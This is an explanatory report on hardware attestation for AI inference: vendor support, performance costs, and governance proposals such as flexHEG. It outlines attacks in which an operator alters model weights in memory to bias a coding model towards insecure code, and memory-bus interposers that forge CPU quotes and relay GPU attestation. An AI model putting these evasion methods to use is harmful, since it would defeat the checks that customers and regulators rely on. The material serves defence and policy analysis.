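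An operator may verify a model's weights before loading them, but a component with enough privileges can change them afterwards in the server's or GPU's memory. Eclypsium calls this an "integrity gap" in a report quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). System prompts and adapters have the same weakness. The file on disk stays unchanged, so checking its hash again would not reveal the change.

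Many components have the necessary privileges, including firmware, management processors and attached devices. Geller (2026) explains in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that the easiest target is the host's own software, such as its operating system and graphics driver. Eclypsium also warns that an attacker could bias a coding model towards writing code with a particular security flaw. That would be harder to notice than bad medical advice, because the flawed code might otherwise work normally.

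What the demonstration means for attested GPUs depends on whether confidential computing mode was on, which the article does not mention. According to the article, NVIDIA responded that the industry already knew of these scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. That response suggests the demonstration ran without such protections. Eclypsium used NVIDIA's platform but considers other companies' hardware open to the same kind of attack.

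With the GPU's confidential computing mode off, a host can change weights in GPU memory directly. A customer who requires the joint CPU and GPU check should refuse to use such a server. With the mode on, the firewall should block the host's access to that memory, so an attacker would have to exploit a flaw in the CPU or take over software inside the confidential virtual machine, such as the inference server. The measurements would still match after either attack, because they describe what the machine loaded beforehand.

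Rerunning a random sample of answers would rarely catch a change that affected only one answer in 100,000. An auditor who suspected that the change targeted a particular subject could improve the chance of catching it by testing questions on that subject, as long as the altered weights were still in memory.

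## What can someone with physical access to the server do?

Someone who can open a server can attach inexpensive equipment to its memory, extract the key that the CPU's attestation quotes depend on, and forge quotes for unprotected software. Researchers did this in 2025 on a fully updated Intel machine. They then passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workload ran unprotected.

Customers of large cloud providers may reasonably accept this risk. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. Rezabek and colleagues add that a provider caught tampering with its own servers would lose far more than it gained.

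When a developer makes claims to a regulator about its own data centre, or a state makes them under a treaty, the party under examination owns the servers, employs the technicians and can spend as long as it likes on an attack. Imamura recommends keeping the machines that produce evidence away from anyone with an incentive to cheat, and suggests cloud providers as neutral hosts, but that is hard to do when the claim is about the developer's own machines.

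### Three attacks on the memory bus

A server's CPU keeps most of its data in memory modules that plug into slots on the motherboard. The CPU encrypts a confidential virtual machine's data before sending it to the modules, so the wires connecting them to the CPU, called the *memory bus*, should carry only ciphertext. In all three attacks, researchers inserted a small circuit board called an *interposer* between a module and its slot.

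| Attack | Memory type | Protection attacked | What the interposer does | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Records encrypted traffic | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Redirects memory accesses | About $50 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Records encrypted traffic | Under $1,000 |

Intel (2025) describes WireTap as passive, because the interposer only observes, and Battering RAM as active, because it gives the attacker read and write access to protected memory. Keysight (2025), a maker of measuring instruments, puts the cost of the two interposers at $50 to $1,000.

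SGX is older than TDX and protects single programs. Intel's own SGX programs sign TDX quotes, so someone who breaks SGX on a TDX server can also forge evidence about confidential virtual machines. WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on an older generation of servers, but TEE.fail extended the threat to the processors that people now use with attested GPUs.

Earlier research put the cost of recording a server's memory traffic at around $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues did it for under $1,000 with second-hand parts and concluded that hobbyists could do the same. According to the Ritual engineer's survey, it takes about 15 minutes, compared with under 45 minutes for WireTap. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which a dishonest operator already has.

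### Why encrypted memory gave away its contents

In outline, the CPU computes the ciphertext C as

C = E(k, a, P)

where k is a secret key, a is the memory address and P is the data. This encryption is *deterministic*. If the CPU writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears on the bus both times. An observer without the key can recognise these repeats and, when the data has only a few possible values, work out which ciphertext stands for which value. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys by observing such patterns.

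Intel's earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, avoided this by changing an input at every write:

C = E(k, a, v, P)

Here v is a value that never repeats for that address. The older design could also detect altered or replayed memory, but these protections required extra work and storage for every block and did not scale well. Chuang and colleagues attribute their removal to Intel's effort to expand encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Without integrity protection, a CPU can accept data from the wrong place without detecting the error, which helps an active attack such as Battering RAM.

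Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the encryption in existing processors with a microcode update. AMD's newest server processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory. It did not stop Chuang and colleagues, who read the memory bus directly, from extracting signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on an AMD Zen 5 system.

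Memory encryption still defeats simpler physical attacks. Rezabek and colleagues point out that it protects against someone who removes the memory modules and reads them elsewhere.

### The GPU report from another computer

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) notes that the GPU's protection requires a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. Chuang and colleagues exploited that dependence without attacking the GPU's own keys.

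The researchers first extracted an Intel *provisioning certification key*, which certifies the keys that sign quotes. Intel rated the machine "UpToDate", its highest status, so the attack did not rely on old firmware. With the extracted key, they could certify their own signing key and sign any quote they liked. In one demonstration, a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements passed standard verification at the "UpToDate" level.

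Chuang and colleagues next attacked dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running software in TDX machines. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it were their own, using two applications: a host for programming notebooks and a chat interface for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while the work ran outside any trusted execution environment.

The GPU's report does not name the virtual machine it serves, so the customer relies on the CPU's quote to connect them. Applied to the customer's claim about an H100 and a particular model, the attack has these effects:

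| Condition | Evidence the customer sees | Actual situation |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is genuine | Valid NVIDIA signature and certificates | True of the borrowed GPU |
| Its firmware and configuration are as expected | Matching measurements | True of the borrowed GPU |
| It served this virtual machine | A CPU quote that includes a hash of the GPU's report | False |
| The virtual machine loaded this model | The expected software measurements and weight hash | Unknown, because the attacker wrote these values |
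| The model produced this answer | A receipt signed with the key named in the quote | Unknown, because the attacker holds that key |

The chain breaks at the third condition. The joint check described earlier, in which the customer recomputes D = H(n, K, R), would still pass. The nonce n is fresh and the GPU report R is genuine. But the attacker chose the public key K and signed the quote containing D, so a correct D no longer shows that trustworthy software obtained R from its own GPU.

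Revoking the GPU's certificate would not help, because the borrowed GPU worked as intended. Intel could revoke the exploited CPU's certificate once it identified the machine, but a forged quote can look just like a real one, and the attacker can buy another server.

The attack also affects developers who use attestation to protect their weights. A key server that accepts any valid quote would send the decryption key to the attacker's unprotected machine. Rerunning a sample of answers still helps an auditor who is mainly concerned about a substituted model, because that test does not depend on the CPU's key.

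### Memory inside the GPU package

Reading an H100's memory directly would be much harder. Its high-bandwidth memory is inside the same package as the processor, so there is no slot for an interposer. An attacker would have to open the package and probe very fine connections while the GPU kept running. None of the three 2025 attacks involved this.

A successful attacker would not have to break any encryption. Cards with GDDR memory, such as the RTX PRO 6000, are probably intermediate in difficulty. Their memory chips are outside the processor's package, so the wires are easier to reach, but the chips are soldered in place and the signals are very fast.

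TEE.fail shows how an operator can avoid this difficulty. With a forged CPU quote, the operator can run the model on a GPU with confidential computing mode off and read the GPU's memory using ordinary software.

### What the chip makers promise

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all treat these attacks as out of scope. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected, and says the research does not change its position on such attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations because the attacks are out of scope. NVIDIA's published threat model excludes physical attacks in general.

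Chuang and colleagues reply that many services use this hardware so that customers do not have to trust the operator. For example, BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain's infrastructure, handles millions of dollars each month, and they showed that a malicious operator could extract its secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. Schneier (2025) goes further in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, calling physical access "exactly the threat model" that the technology is supposed to address.

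The vendors had stated their exclusions before the attacks. But the Confidential Computing Consortium counts listening on a memory bus as in scope, so a customer could easily have expected protection from it.

Research designs can leave the same gap. Chantasantitam and colleagues, whose system attests how a language model was trained and tested, exclude memory-bus interposers and the physical swapping of GPUs from their threat model. This is normal for rented cloud machines, but a regulator who applied the design unchanged to a developer's own data centre would fail to account for much of what the developer could do.

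No hardware fix had arrived by September 2026, when *TEE Anchor* described waiting for one as unrealistic. New ways to forge CPU evidence also appeared that year, including *DDRop* on Intel machines and Fabricked on AMD ones.

### Proving that a server is in a known data centre

If a chip cannot withstand physical attacks by its owner, a customer can at least try to find out who the owner is, but an ordinary quote does not identify them. According to the Ritual engineer's survey, Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, but an Intel quote from Google's cloud carries no Google signature. Anyone could run that firmware on their own TDX server and produce evidence that looks the same. Microsoft provides a certificate showing that a machine is in Azure, and Google was reportedly working on a way to identify its own machines.

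Rezabek and colleagues' *Proof of Cloud* adds evidence from the server's TPM, a security chip separate from the CPU. The stronger version of the design covers a rented server whose host software the customer does not trust:

1. The data centre's owner issues a certificate for the server's TPM.
2. As the server starts, an Intel feature measures the hypervisor and a software TPM, and records the results in the physical TPM.
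3. The software TPM gets a signing key that works only if those measurements match approved values.
4. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the matching public key in its own CPU quote.
5. The verifier sends nonces and obtains both the TPM's evidence and the CPU's quote. It then checks the owner's certificate, the key's hash and the measurements that should appear in both.

The certificate identifies the machine, and the measurements identify its software. Two servers with the same software have identical measurements, so matching measurements alone would not show that the evidence came from one machine.

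The researchers built the system in Google's cloud and timed each operation 500 times. A quote from a virtual TPM took about 0.3 seconds, an Intel quote about 0.05 seconds and the comparison about 0.2 seconds, for a total of roughly 0.6 seconds. A physical TPM took about 0.55 seconds, and an Intel quote on a local server took 1.1 seconds. With those slower figures, the total would be about 1.85 seconds. Either delay is acceptable once at the start of a session but would be inconvenient if repeated for every answer.

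Rezabek and colleagues also proved that a host controlling all the software on a server cannot falsely claim to be in the trusted data centre. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the CPU's signature, and TEE.fail breaks that assumption. Someone who has extracted a signing key from a server at home might rent a genuine cloud server, collect its TPM evidence and write the hash of its TPM key into a forged quote. To catch this, the verifier would also need to check that the CPU named in the Intel certificate belongs to the cloud provider.

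Adoption also depends on the providers, which have to certify their TPMs and give customers access to them. Of the five providers the researchers compared, only Google fully supported both versions of the design. The tests did not include GPUs. A service that wanted both protections could put a hash of the TPM's key, K and R in the quote's report data.

### Registries of approved machines

A simpler approach is to list the CPUs held by trustworthy parties. Every Intel and AMD server processor has a unique identifier. In *TEE Anchor*, the organisation that owns a machine signs a certificate containing this identifier, and the verifier compares it with the one in the CPU's evidence. The extra check took about 5.2 milliseconds on a TDX machine.

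This works even against an attacker with a stolen key, unless the key was extracted from a machine on the list. The chip maker's certificate ties each key to the processor it came from, so a quote forged with a key from any other server still carries that server's identifier.

Intel has a similar system called Platform Ownership Endorsements. The server's owner signs an identifier that changes after a factory reset, so a reset invalidates the old endorsement. According to *TEE Anchor*, Intel was shipping the system with its attestation software by September 2026. AMD offers registered cloud providers a signing key that identifies the provider, but apparently does not offer it to other organisations.

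These systems depend on the owner's record-keeping. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* gives the example of a stolen server that nobody resets. It keeps its identifier and can go on producing approved evidence until the owner revokes its endorsement or the endorsement expires. A dishonest data centre could also hand an approved server to a partner.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which is separate from the research paper of the same name, wants several organisations to maintain a shared registry of machines and their locations. New entries need a majority vote. At the time of the Ritual engineer's survey, only the first of three planned levels was working. At that level, human witnesses confirm that a provider controls a particular server. The engineer objected that checking CPUs one at a time does not scale and that the public could not yet search the registry.

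Blockchain networks responded similarly to the 2025 attacks. Every network that published a response either already had some control over who could operate a server or added some, so a valid quote alone was not enough to join any of them.

At least for physical security, this largely amounts to giving up on the technology and trusting Google, Microsoft or Amazon. The CPU still protects against other customers and against many software attacks by the host, but the customer has to trust the provider's guards and staff. The survey warns that a government could compel a provider to cooperate and forbid it from telling the customer.

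A registry offers even less protection when the suspected attacker owns the servers. A developer's signature on its own list would only confirm that the servers belong to the developer, which the regulator already knew. *TEE Anchor* explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the endorsing organisation's machines. A regulator would need to keep its own list and find some way to supervise the servers on it.

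### Seals and tamper-evident enclosures

One way to supervise people with physical access is to put each server in an enclosure that shows whether anyone has opened it. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted certifier could vouch for machines outside the cloud by combining attestation with such enclosures and records from intrusion sensors. They compare this to Apple's hardware checks for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run some of Apple's AI features. Flashbots points out that Apple controls the whole process and does not let independent parties verify it.

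*Hardware security modules*, the devices banks use to guard cryptographic keys, respond to tampering and may erase their keys. Rob Stubbs, commenting on Schneier's post, argues that protecting a whole server from physical threats would need similar mechanisms. An AI server would be hard to protect this way because it contains eight GPUs, needs powerful cooling and has memory modules that sometimes fail. Someone the regulator trusts would have to watch every repair or reseal the machine afterwards.

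A seal also cannot undo an earlier attack. If the developer extracted a key before the inspector arrived, quotes forged with it would keep working after the server was sealed. The inspector would have to examine the server, perform a factory reset so that it received new keys, and register its new identifier before closing the enclosure. *TEE Anchor* recommends a similar reset when an organisation first deploys a machine.

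After that, the regulator would depend on the quality of the seals and the frequency of inspections. If inspectors visit every six months and find a broken seal, they may have to discard up to six months of evidence. Sensors that report immediately would shorten this period, but their messages would also need protection from the operator.

None of the research described here has tested such an enclosure on a server with attested GPUs. The enclosure may still be the most relevant remedy for a developer's own data centre, because it addresses physical access directly instead of assuming that the owner won't misuse it.

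### Checking location by network delay

A verifier can also estimate how far away a chip is by timing its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if a reply takes time t, the chip's distance d must satisfy

d ≤ ct/2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the verifier's server. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer unless another device can answer for it.

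Ordinary attestation is too slow to locate a server by its response time. An Intel quote that takes 50 milliseconds could come from 7,500 kilometres away, even before counting network delays. A virtual TPM's 0.3 seconds would allow 45,000 kilometres, more than the distance around the Earth. A practical system would need the chip to answer a random challenge quickly and sign the record afterwards. Rezabek and colleagues also criticise delay-based methods because network noise makes them inaccurate. Alternatives such as GPS need extra hardware that the operator might interfere with.

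Measuring how quickly a chip replies to a verifier could help establish which country it is in, which matters for export controls. This gives little protection against an interposer, since a server can be in the right city and still have one attached. If the operator has extracted the key that signs the replies, a different computer near the verifier could answer in the chip's place. TEE.fail did not extract any GPU keys, so a check that relied on the GPU's own signature would be more resistant to that attack.

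NVIDIA's opt-in fleet-monitoring service does not provide this kind of proof. In its announcement, NVIDIA describes a dashboard that groups machines enrolled in the same physical or cloud location into "compute zones", and says its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology. The announcement does not mention timing replies or having the GPU sign its location. A regulator would rely on the locations the company had entered.

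## Which accelerators and AI services offer attestation, and at what cost?

NVIDIA and AMD describe GPUs that can prove their own identity to a remote party. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips rely on other parts of the server for their evidence. Apple, Google and Meta use attestation in private AI services for phone users, but as of a May 2026 survey, the main model developers had not added it to the interfaces they sell to businesses.

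### Chips that sign their own evidence

According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations all support attestation, which each GPU performs with a key inside the chip. Vera Rubin extends the protection from a server to a rack. Its NVL72 system puts 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them in one security domain. This would suit models too large for eight GPUs, but a verifier would have to account for more than a hundred processors.

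NVIDIA also offers "confidential bare metal", in which an AI lab operates and verifies dedicated servers itself, without having to trust the infrastructure provider. This helps the lab protect its weights in someone else's data center. It is less useful to a regulator examining the lab, because the lab controls the software.

AMD lists secure boot, encrypted GPU communication and attestation among the features of its Instinct MI350P. The GPU's identity uses DICE, a standard method of deriving a device's keys from a built-in secret and hashes of its firmware. For its CPUs, AMD has developed SEV-TIO to support TDISP, the standard that could replace bounce buffers. SEV-TIO lets a confidential virtual machine retrieve a device's identity and configuration and then share private memory with it.

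AMD's (2026) launch announcement for the newer MI400 series mentions secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs but not attestation. The MI400 may well support it, since launch announcements leave out a lot, but a buyer who needs attestation should ask AMD before ordering. These descriptions of AMD's attestation process come from AMD itself, whereas outside researchers have reconstructed much of NVIDIA's.

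### Chips that rely on the surrounding system

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses Nitro in its servers, which combines custom cards, a security chip and a small hypervisor to separate customers' virtual machines from Amazon's staff. In September 2025, AWS made attestation generally available for its virtual machines, including those with AI chips (AWS, 2025). AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* lists machine types with Trainium2 and several with NVIDIA GPUs as supported.

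The Nitro hypervisor signs the evidence. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* lists registers for the boot program, its command line and the rules for which boot programs may run. The boot program contains hashes of the software it may load next, so a customer can check the whole software image against a few values. None of the listed registers covers the accelerator's firmware. Two registers for early boot code that AWS controls hold constant values. AWS can therefore update that code without breaking customers' checks, but customers cannot see when it changes.

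A Trainium customer can therefore verify their own software but has to trust AWS about the chip. AWSInsider (2024) quotes AWS as saying that no Amazon employee has a mechanism to access data that customers send to an accelerator. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) describes the Nitro Isolation Engine, a component with 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof that virtual machines stay isolated. This proof is much stronger evidence of isolation than ordinary testing, but it doesn't show a remote customer what firmware a particular Trainium chip is running.

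Google takes a similar approach with its TPUs. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a "hardened TPU platform", available from the sixth generation. Google says the platform's security properties are comparable to those of a typical TEE. The attestation keys belong to Titan, Google's separate security chip, and Google's internal services compare the evidence with internal reference values.

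| | NVIDIA Hopper, Blackwell, Vera Rubin | AMD Instinct MI350P | Google TPU | AWS Trainium2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | In the GPU | DICE identity for the GPU | Titan chip | Nitro system |
| Signed evidence | GPU firmware and configuration | GPU identity and attestation | Server software, from early boot to operating system | Virtual machine's boot software |
| Who checks it | Customer or NVIDIA's service | Customer's virtual machine, where SEV-TIO is in use | Google's internal services | Customer or a key service |
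| Memory and links | Firewall around memory, encrypted PCIe, encrypted NVLink from Blackwell | Encrypted GPU communication | Hardened platform, encrypted channels between servers | Isolation by Nitro |
| Where customers get it | Several clouds, or their own servers | Their own servers | Inside Google's Private AI Compute | Amazon's cloud |

In the last two columns, the customer has to trust a single company, Google or Amazon, which designs the accelerator, holds the signing keys and runs the data centre. With an NVIDIA GPU in Google's cloud, the evidence about the GPU comes from NVIDIA instead of the operator. This difference matters little to a customer who already trusts Google with their email, but a regulator investigating models that Google runs on its own accelerators would have to rely on evidence from Google.

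*EnclaveX* mentions processors from Graphcore, a British chip company, alongside NVIDIA's GPUs as accelerators with trusted execution environments. Graphcore and researchers at Microsoft tried an experimental design that put a root of trust and encryption engines on the accelerator itself and did not need a protected CPU. A design like that could avoid the weakness that TEE.fail exploited, but it remained a research project.

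### Private AI services for phone users

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to run AI requests that are too demanding for its phones and computers. It originally used only Apple's own chips and data centres. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some requests would run in Google's cloud, on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors with TDX.

The new design addresses several of the attacks on ordinary confidential computing:

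- For components that could leak user data, attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Someone who had extracted an Intel signing key would still need to defeat the other one.
- Apple keeps a ledger of every Google machine in the fleet, from which nobody can remove entries. A server outside the ledger should fail even if its evidence looks genuine.
- Apple counts the host's software as part of the system that has to be trustworthy and open to inspection, instead of relying on the virtual machine's walls alone.
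- A separate confidential virtual machine holds the attested keys and receives no outside input, so a malicious prompt cannot attack it directly.

Apple also promises to publish all the binaries and to give researchers access to live machines. Its devices accept only software Apple has approved, so users still depend on Apple to approve the right software. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a preview over the summer, so users in the first weeks may not have had all of them.

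Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, runs Gemini models on TPUs for features on Pixel phones. NCC Group, which also reviewed Meta's system, spent 100 person-days on it. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, explain how a phone decides to trust the service:

1. The phone already has a public key for the service and encrypts its request with it.
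2. A Google system called Keystore holds the matching private key.
3. The server that receives the request sends its attestation evidence to Borg Prime, which manages all the tasks on Google's network.
4. If the evidence passes, Borg Prime issues a signed token.
5. Keystore decrypts data for the server only if it presents that token.

The phone doesn't have to verify the evidence itself. The design protects users against a rogue administrator but not against Google. An administrator would have to get past Borg Prime, Keystore or the TPU hardware, each with its own safeguards. Anderson and colleagues write that user data could reach outsiders only if Google "as a whole organization" decided to expose it, for instance by having Borg Prime issue a fraudulent token.

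Anderson and colleagues call this power unavoidable because whoever builds the hardware could add a hidden way to extract data, and because computing on encrypted data is far too slow for AI. They are right about the hardware builder, but a service can divide the power between a builder and an operator, as Apple now does, so that neither company can use it alone. The review also left out the phone apps and the AMD-based platform that protects the CPU side of the service.

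Google publishes hashes of the service's programs in a ledger. At launch, outside experts could not inspect the attestation evidence, though Google planned to allow it later.

Meta's Private Processing gives WhatsApp users a more direct check than Google's tokens do, because the app itself examines the attestation evidence. But the relay attacks described earlier still threatened that check in September 2026.

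### Model developers' interfaces

Businesses mostly use large models by connecting their software to an application programming interface (API). Ansari's September 2026 survey examined four of these: Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock. None offered attested inference. Google and Amazon had suitable technology elsewhere in their clouds, but Ansari found no documentation of confidential inference from Anthropic or OpenAI. The survey relied on vendor documents saved on 22 May, so it would have missed later additions.

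In June, Google's next announcement, *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026), introduced confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 as a preview and made H100s generally available in a service for organisations that pool confidential data. Google also released open-source software that encrypts prompts so that only an attested inference server can read them. All of this is for customers who run a model themselves, and the announcement does not offer attestation for Gemini through Vertex AI.

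Amazon's position is similar. Wilson's slides, also from June, present Nitro attestation as a way to protect language models, but the proof covers a virtual machine image the customer builds. Anthropic's research design for confidential inference would not give each customer a receipt either.

A business that needs attested answers therefore has to give up the strongest closed models and either run an open-weight model on confidential hardware or buy from a smaller provider such as Tinfoil. Ansari attributes the gap to vendors' product decisions, not to missing technology. This seems fair for proving that a prompt went to a protected machine, which Apple and Meta do for very large numbers of people. Proving which secret weights produced an answer would take more work.

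### What confidential mode costs

The cost varies widely with the software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* measured losses from nearly zero to about 39 per cent on the same server, which had eight B200s. Each comparison used the same disks, model and GPUs, and changed only whether the GPU's confidential mode and Intel's TDX were on. The following results are for 64 simultaneous requests:

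| Model and measurement | Mode off | Mode on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one GPU, unmodified software | | | |
| Tokens per second | 11,137 | 6,805 | −38.9% |
| Time to first token | 259 ms | 409 ms | +58% |
| Time per later token | 5.48 ms | 8.28 ms | +51% |
| Nemotron 120B, one GPU | | | |
| Tokens per second | 2,637 | 2,592 | −1.7% |
| Time to first token | 1,421 ms | 1,454 ms | +2% |
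| Time per later token | 21.81 ms | 22.17 ms | +2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, eight GPUs | | | |
| Tokens per second | 4,170 | 3,943 | −5.4% |

Qwen3-8B slowed down so much because the GPU had to wait while each new token was copied out. Normally the serving software has the CPU copy the token while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the copy went through a bounce buffer and the two steps could not overlap, so the GPU was busy only 57 per cent of the time, down from 74. Nemotron's design prevents this overlap even with the mode off, so turning it on slowed that model only slightly.

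NVIDIA has developed patches that move the copying to a separate worker. With them, a 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU lost a median of 1.2 per cent across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, and 6.5 per cent at worst.

Another cost comes from sending commands. For each token, the CPU may launch almost 200 small programs on the GPU, and it sends each command over an encrypted channel. A launch took 3.45 microseconds with the mode off and 15.7 with it on. In outline,

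added time per token step = number of launches × 12.25 µs

In one test with about 185 launches, this gives a delay of 2.27 milliseconds, close to the measured 2.28. The software can avoid most of this delay by recording the sequence of launches once and replaying it with a single command. In a synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

Encrypting NVLink traffic also slows models that span several GPUs. Encryption reduced the speed of large exchanges between GPUs by roughly 10 to 18 per cent, and small writes took about four times as long. The GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing the prompt, so throughput falls most when answers are short. With eight GPUs and a 1,024-token prompt, MiniMax-M2.7 lost about 14 per cent of its throughput on 256-token answers but only a few per cent on 2,048-token answers. Training throughput on eight GPUs fell by 10 to 13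 per cent, because the GPUs exchange data throughout training.

The arithmetic inside the GPU ran at almost full speed, and energy use did not rise. The benchmark comes from Confidential.ai. Judging by its name, the company may have an interest in reporting low overhead, but it published the bad results with the good ones and explained why they differed.

Studies of older GPUs show the same spread. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured a throughput loss of 4 to 8 per cent on H100s, which shrank with longer prompts and more requests processed together. *EnclaveX* measured a loss on an H200 of 62.8 per cent with one request at a time and 35.0 per cent with 64. Its model had only 8 billion parameters, so each step was short and fixed delays took up a larger share of it. NVIDIA's claim of "up to 98%" of normal performance is achievable, but it describes a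 well-configured system, and a buyer should test their own model before budgeting.

Chrapek and colleagues also ran Llama 2 models entirely on protected Intel CPUs, where throughput fell by less than 10 per cent on a single processor. With this setup, the customer checks only one attestation quote and doesn't have to link it to a GPU. They found that using CPUs could be cheaper than using a confidential H100 in some cases, but the 70-billion-parameter model generated text more slowly than a typical person reads.

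### The added time of attestation

*EnclaveX* measured attestation 100 times on a server with Intel TDX and an H200. Collecting the CPU and GPU evidence, checking it and returning the result took 1.16 seconds on average. The verifier was on the same machine, already had Intel's certificates and skipped some of the checks. A customer using distant services would probably wait longer.

*EnclaveX* then adds its own check of the application. Many companies run their software on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many servers, and a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine. The machine's quote would still look correct. *EnclaveX* therefore releases decryption keys only to an application whose hash matches the customer's policy:

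1. The customer attests a key service, which runs in its own TEE, and gives it the policy.
2. The virtual machine starts and sends its CPU and GPU evidence to the key service.
3. The service gives a signing key to a measured module in the virtual machine's kernel.
4. The module hashes the application and signs the result.
5. The service checks this against the policy and sends the application its keys.

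The application check added an average of 0.015 seconds, or about 1.3 per cent, but this is very rough because the reported standard deviation was ten times the average. The test application did nothing except exit, and the researchers installed its signing key by hand. Hashing a model's weights would take far longer.

A service can attest once and then answer many requests over the same connection. If attestation takes 1.16 seconds, it adds about 0.02 seconds per question over 50 questions. Attesting again for every answer would more than double the wait for many short replies, which is a good reason to sign receipts with an attested key instead.

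### Proposals to use attestation in AI governance

Governments might agree to limit the training of dangerous models, but each would want proof that the others were complying. Inspectors could provide it by examining code and data centres, but they would see valuable secrets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes that chips could provide the proof instead, by signing a statement that a model's training used less than an agreed amount of computation. The statement would not reveal the exact amount or anything else about the model.

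The flexHEG proposal puts each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, called a *guarantee processor*. All data and instructions to and from the AI chip pass through this processor. Today's GPU attestation covers firmware and settings, but a guarantee processor could also monitor the computation itself. It could combine signed records from thousands of chips into one claim about a training run. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its keys and could permanently disable the AI chip.

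The devices could just verify claims, or they could enforce rules. For example, a chip might refuse to continue a large training run unless the model had passed a required test. The owner could set the rules, or changing them could require signatures from several states. Devices might also stop working unless they are updated every few months, which would prevent an owner from keeping old rules.

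The devices could restrict a deployed model to approved chips that run it with its safeguards on. Developers can already do something similar with key release, but the enclosure should also resist the physical attacks that defeat key release today.

Ansari argues that rules for deployment need more attention because a model's abilities increasingly depend on how much computation it uses while answering. The thresholds in the EU's AI Act and a since-revoked US executive order counted only training compute. But attestation is far from filling that gap, according to Ansari's ratings. Ansari rated attested inference adequate in two of twelve combinations of an attacker's role and resources, partly effective in six and inadequate in one; the other three did not apply. A signed certificate for every output was not adequate in any of the twelve.

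The most immediate objection to flexHEG devices is that they aren't ready. The flexHEG proposal expects strong physical security and sophisticated verification to take several years. It suggests starting with existing confidential computing, network cards that monitor whole servers, and ordinary locks, seals and cameras. These would provide useful experience, but a state could probably defeat them. Even the finished devices would cover only the chips that contained them, so governments would also have to watch chip factories and look for hidden data centres.

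States would also have to trust whoever made the devices. China has little reason to trust a signature from an American company's closed firmware, and the United States would have the same doubts about a Chinese chip. The proposal therefore calls for open designs, international supervision of production and destructive examination of sample chips. NVIDIA's current attestation is far from meeting these requirements.

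Even perfect hardware could not verify some claims. A chip can record that a model searched for flaws in a computer system, but the record would not show whether the user wanted to repair or exploit them.

The proposal cited the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which would have required certain data centres abroad to protect model weights even from employees with physical access, starting in 2026. The US government withdrew the framework in May 2025. That same month, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which as introduced would have required exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. This would help detect smuggling, but it would not require any evidence about which model a chip was running, and a company could comply without adopting the rest of the chain.

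Surveillance is a harder problem because better engineering could make it worse. A processor with access to all data entering and leaving a chip could report on users as well as developers, and monitoring individual prompts intrudes on privacy much more than counting the computation in a training run. The flexHEG proposal acknowledges that a global system would have "significant potential for abuse". It recommends that several major states approve every rule, and argues that devices limited to verification would give governments no coercive power they lack today. This argument is weak because a government could order every operator to hand over the signed reports and punish those who refused. Safer designs would restrict what the device can sign, such as to totals for a whole training run, so that no government could demand a record of somebody's prompts.
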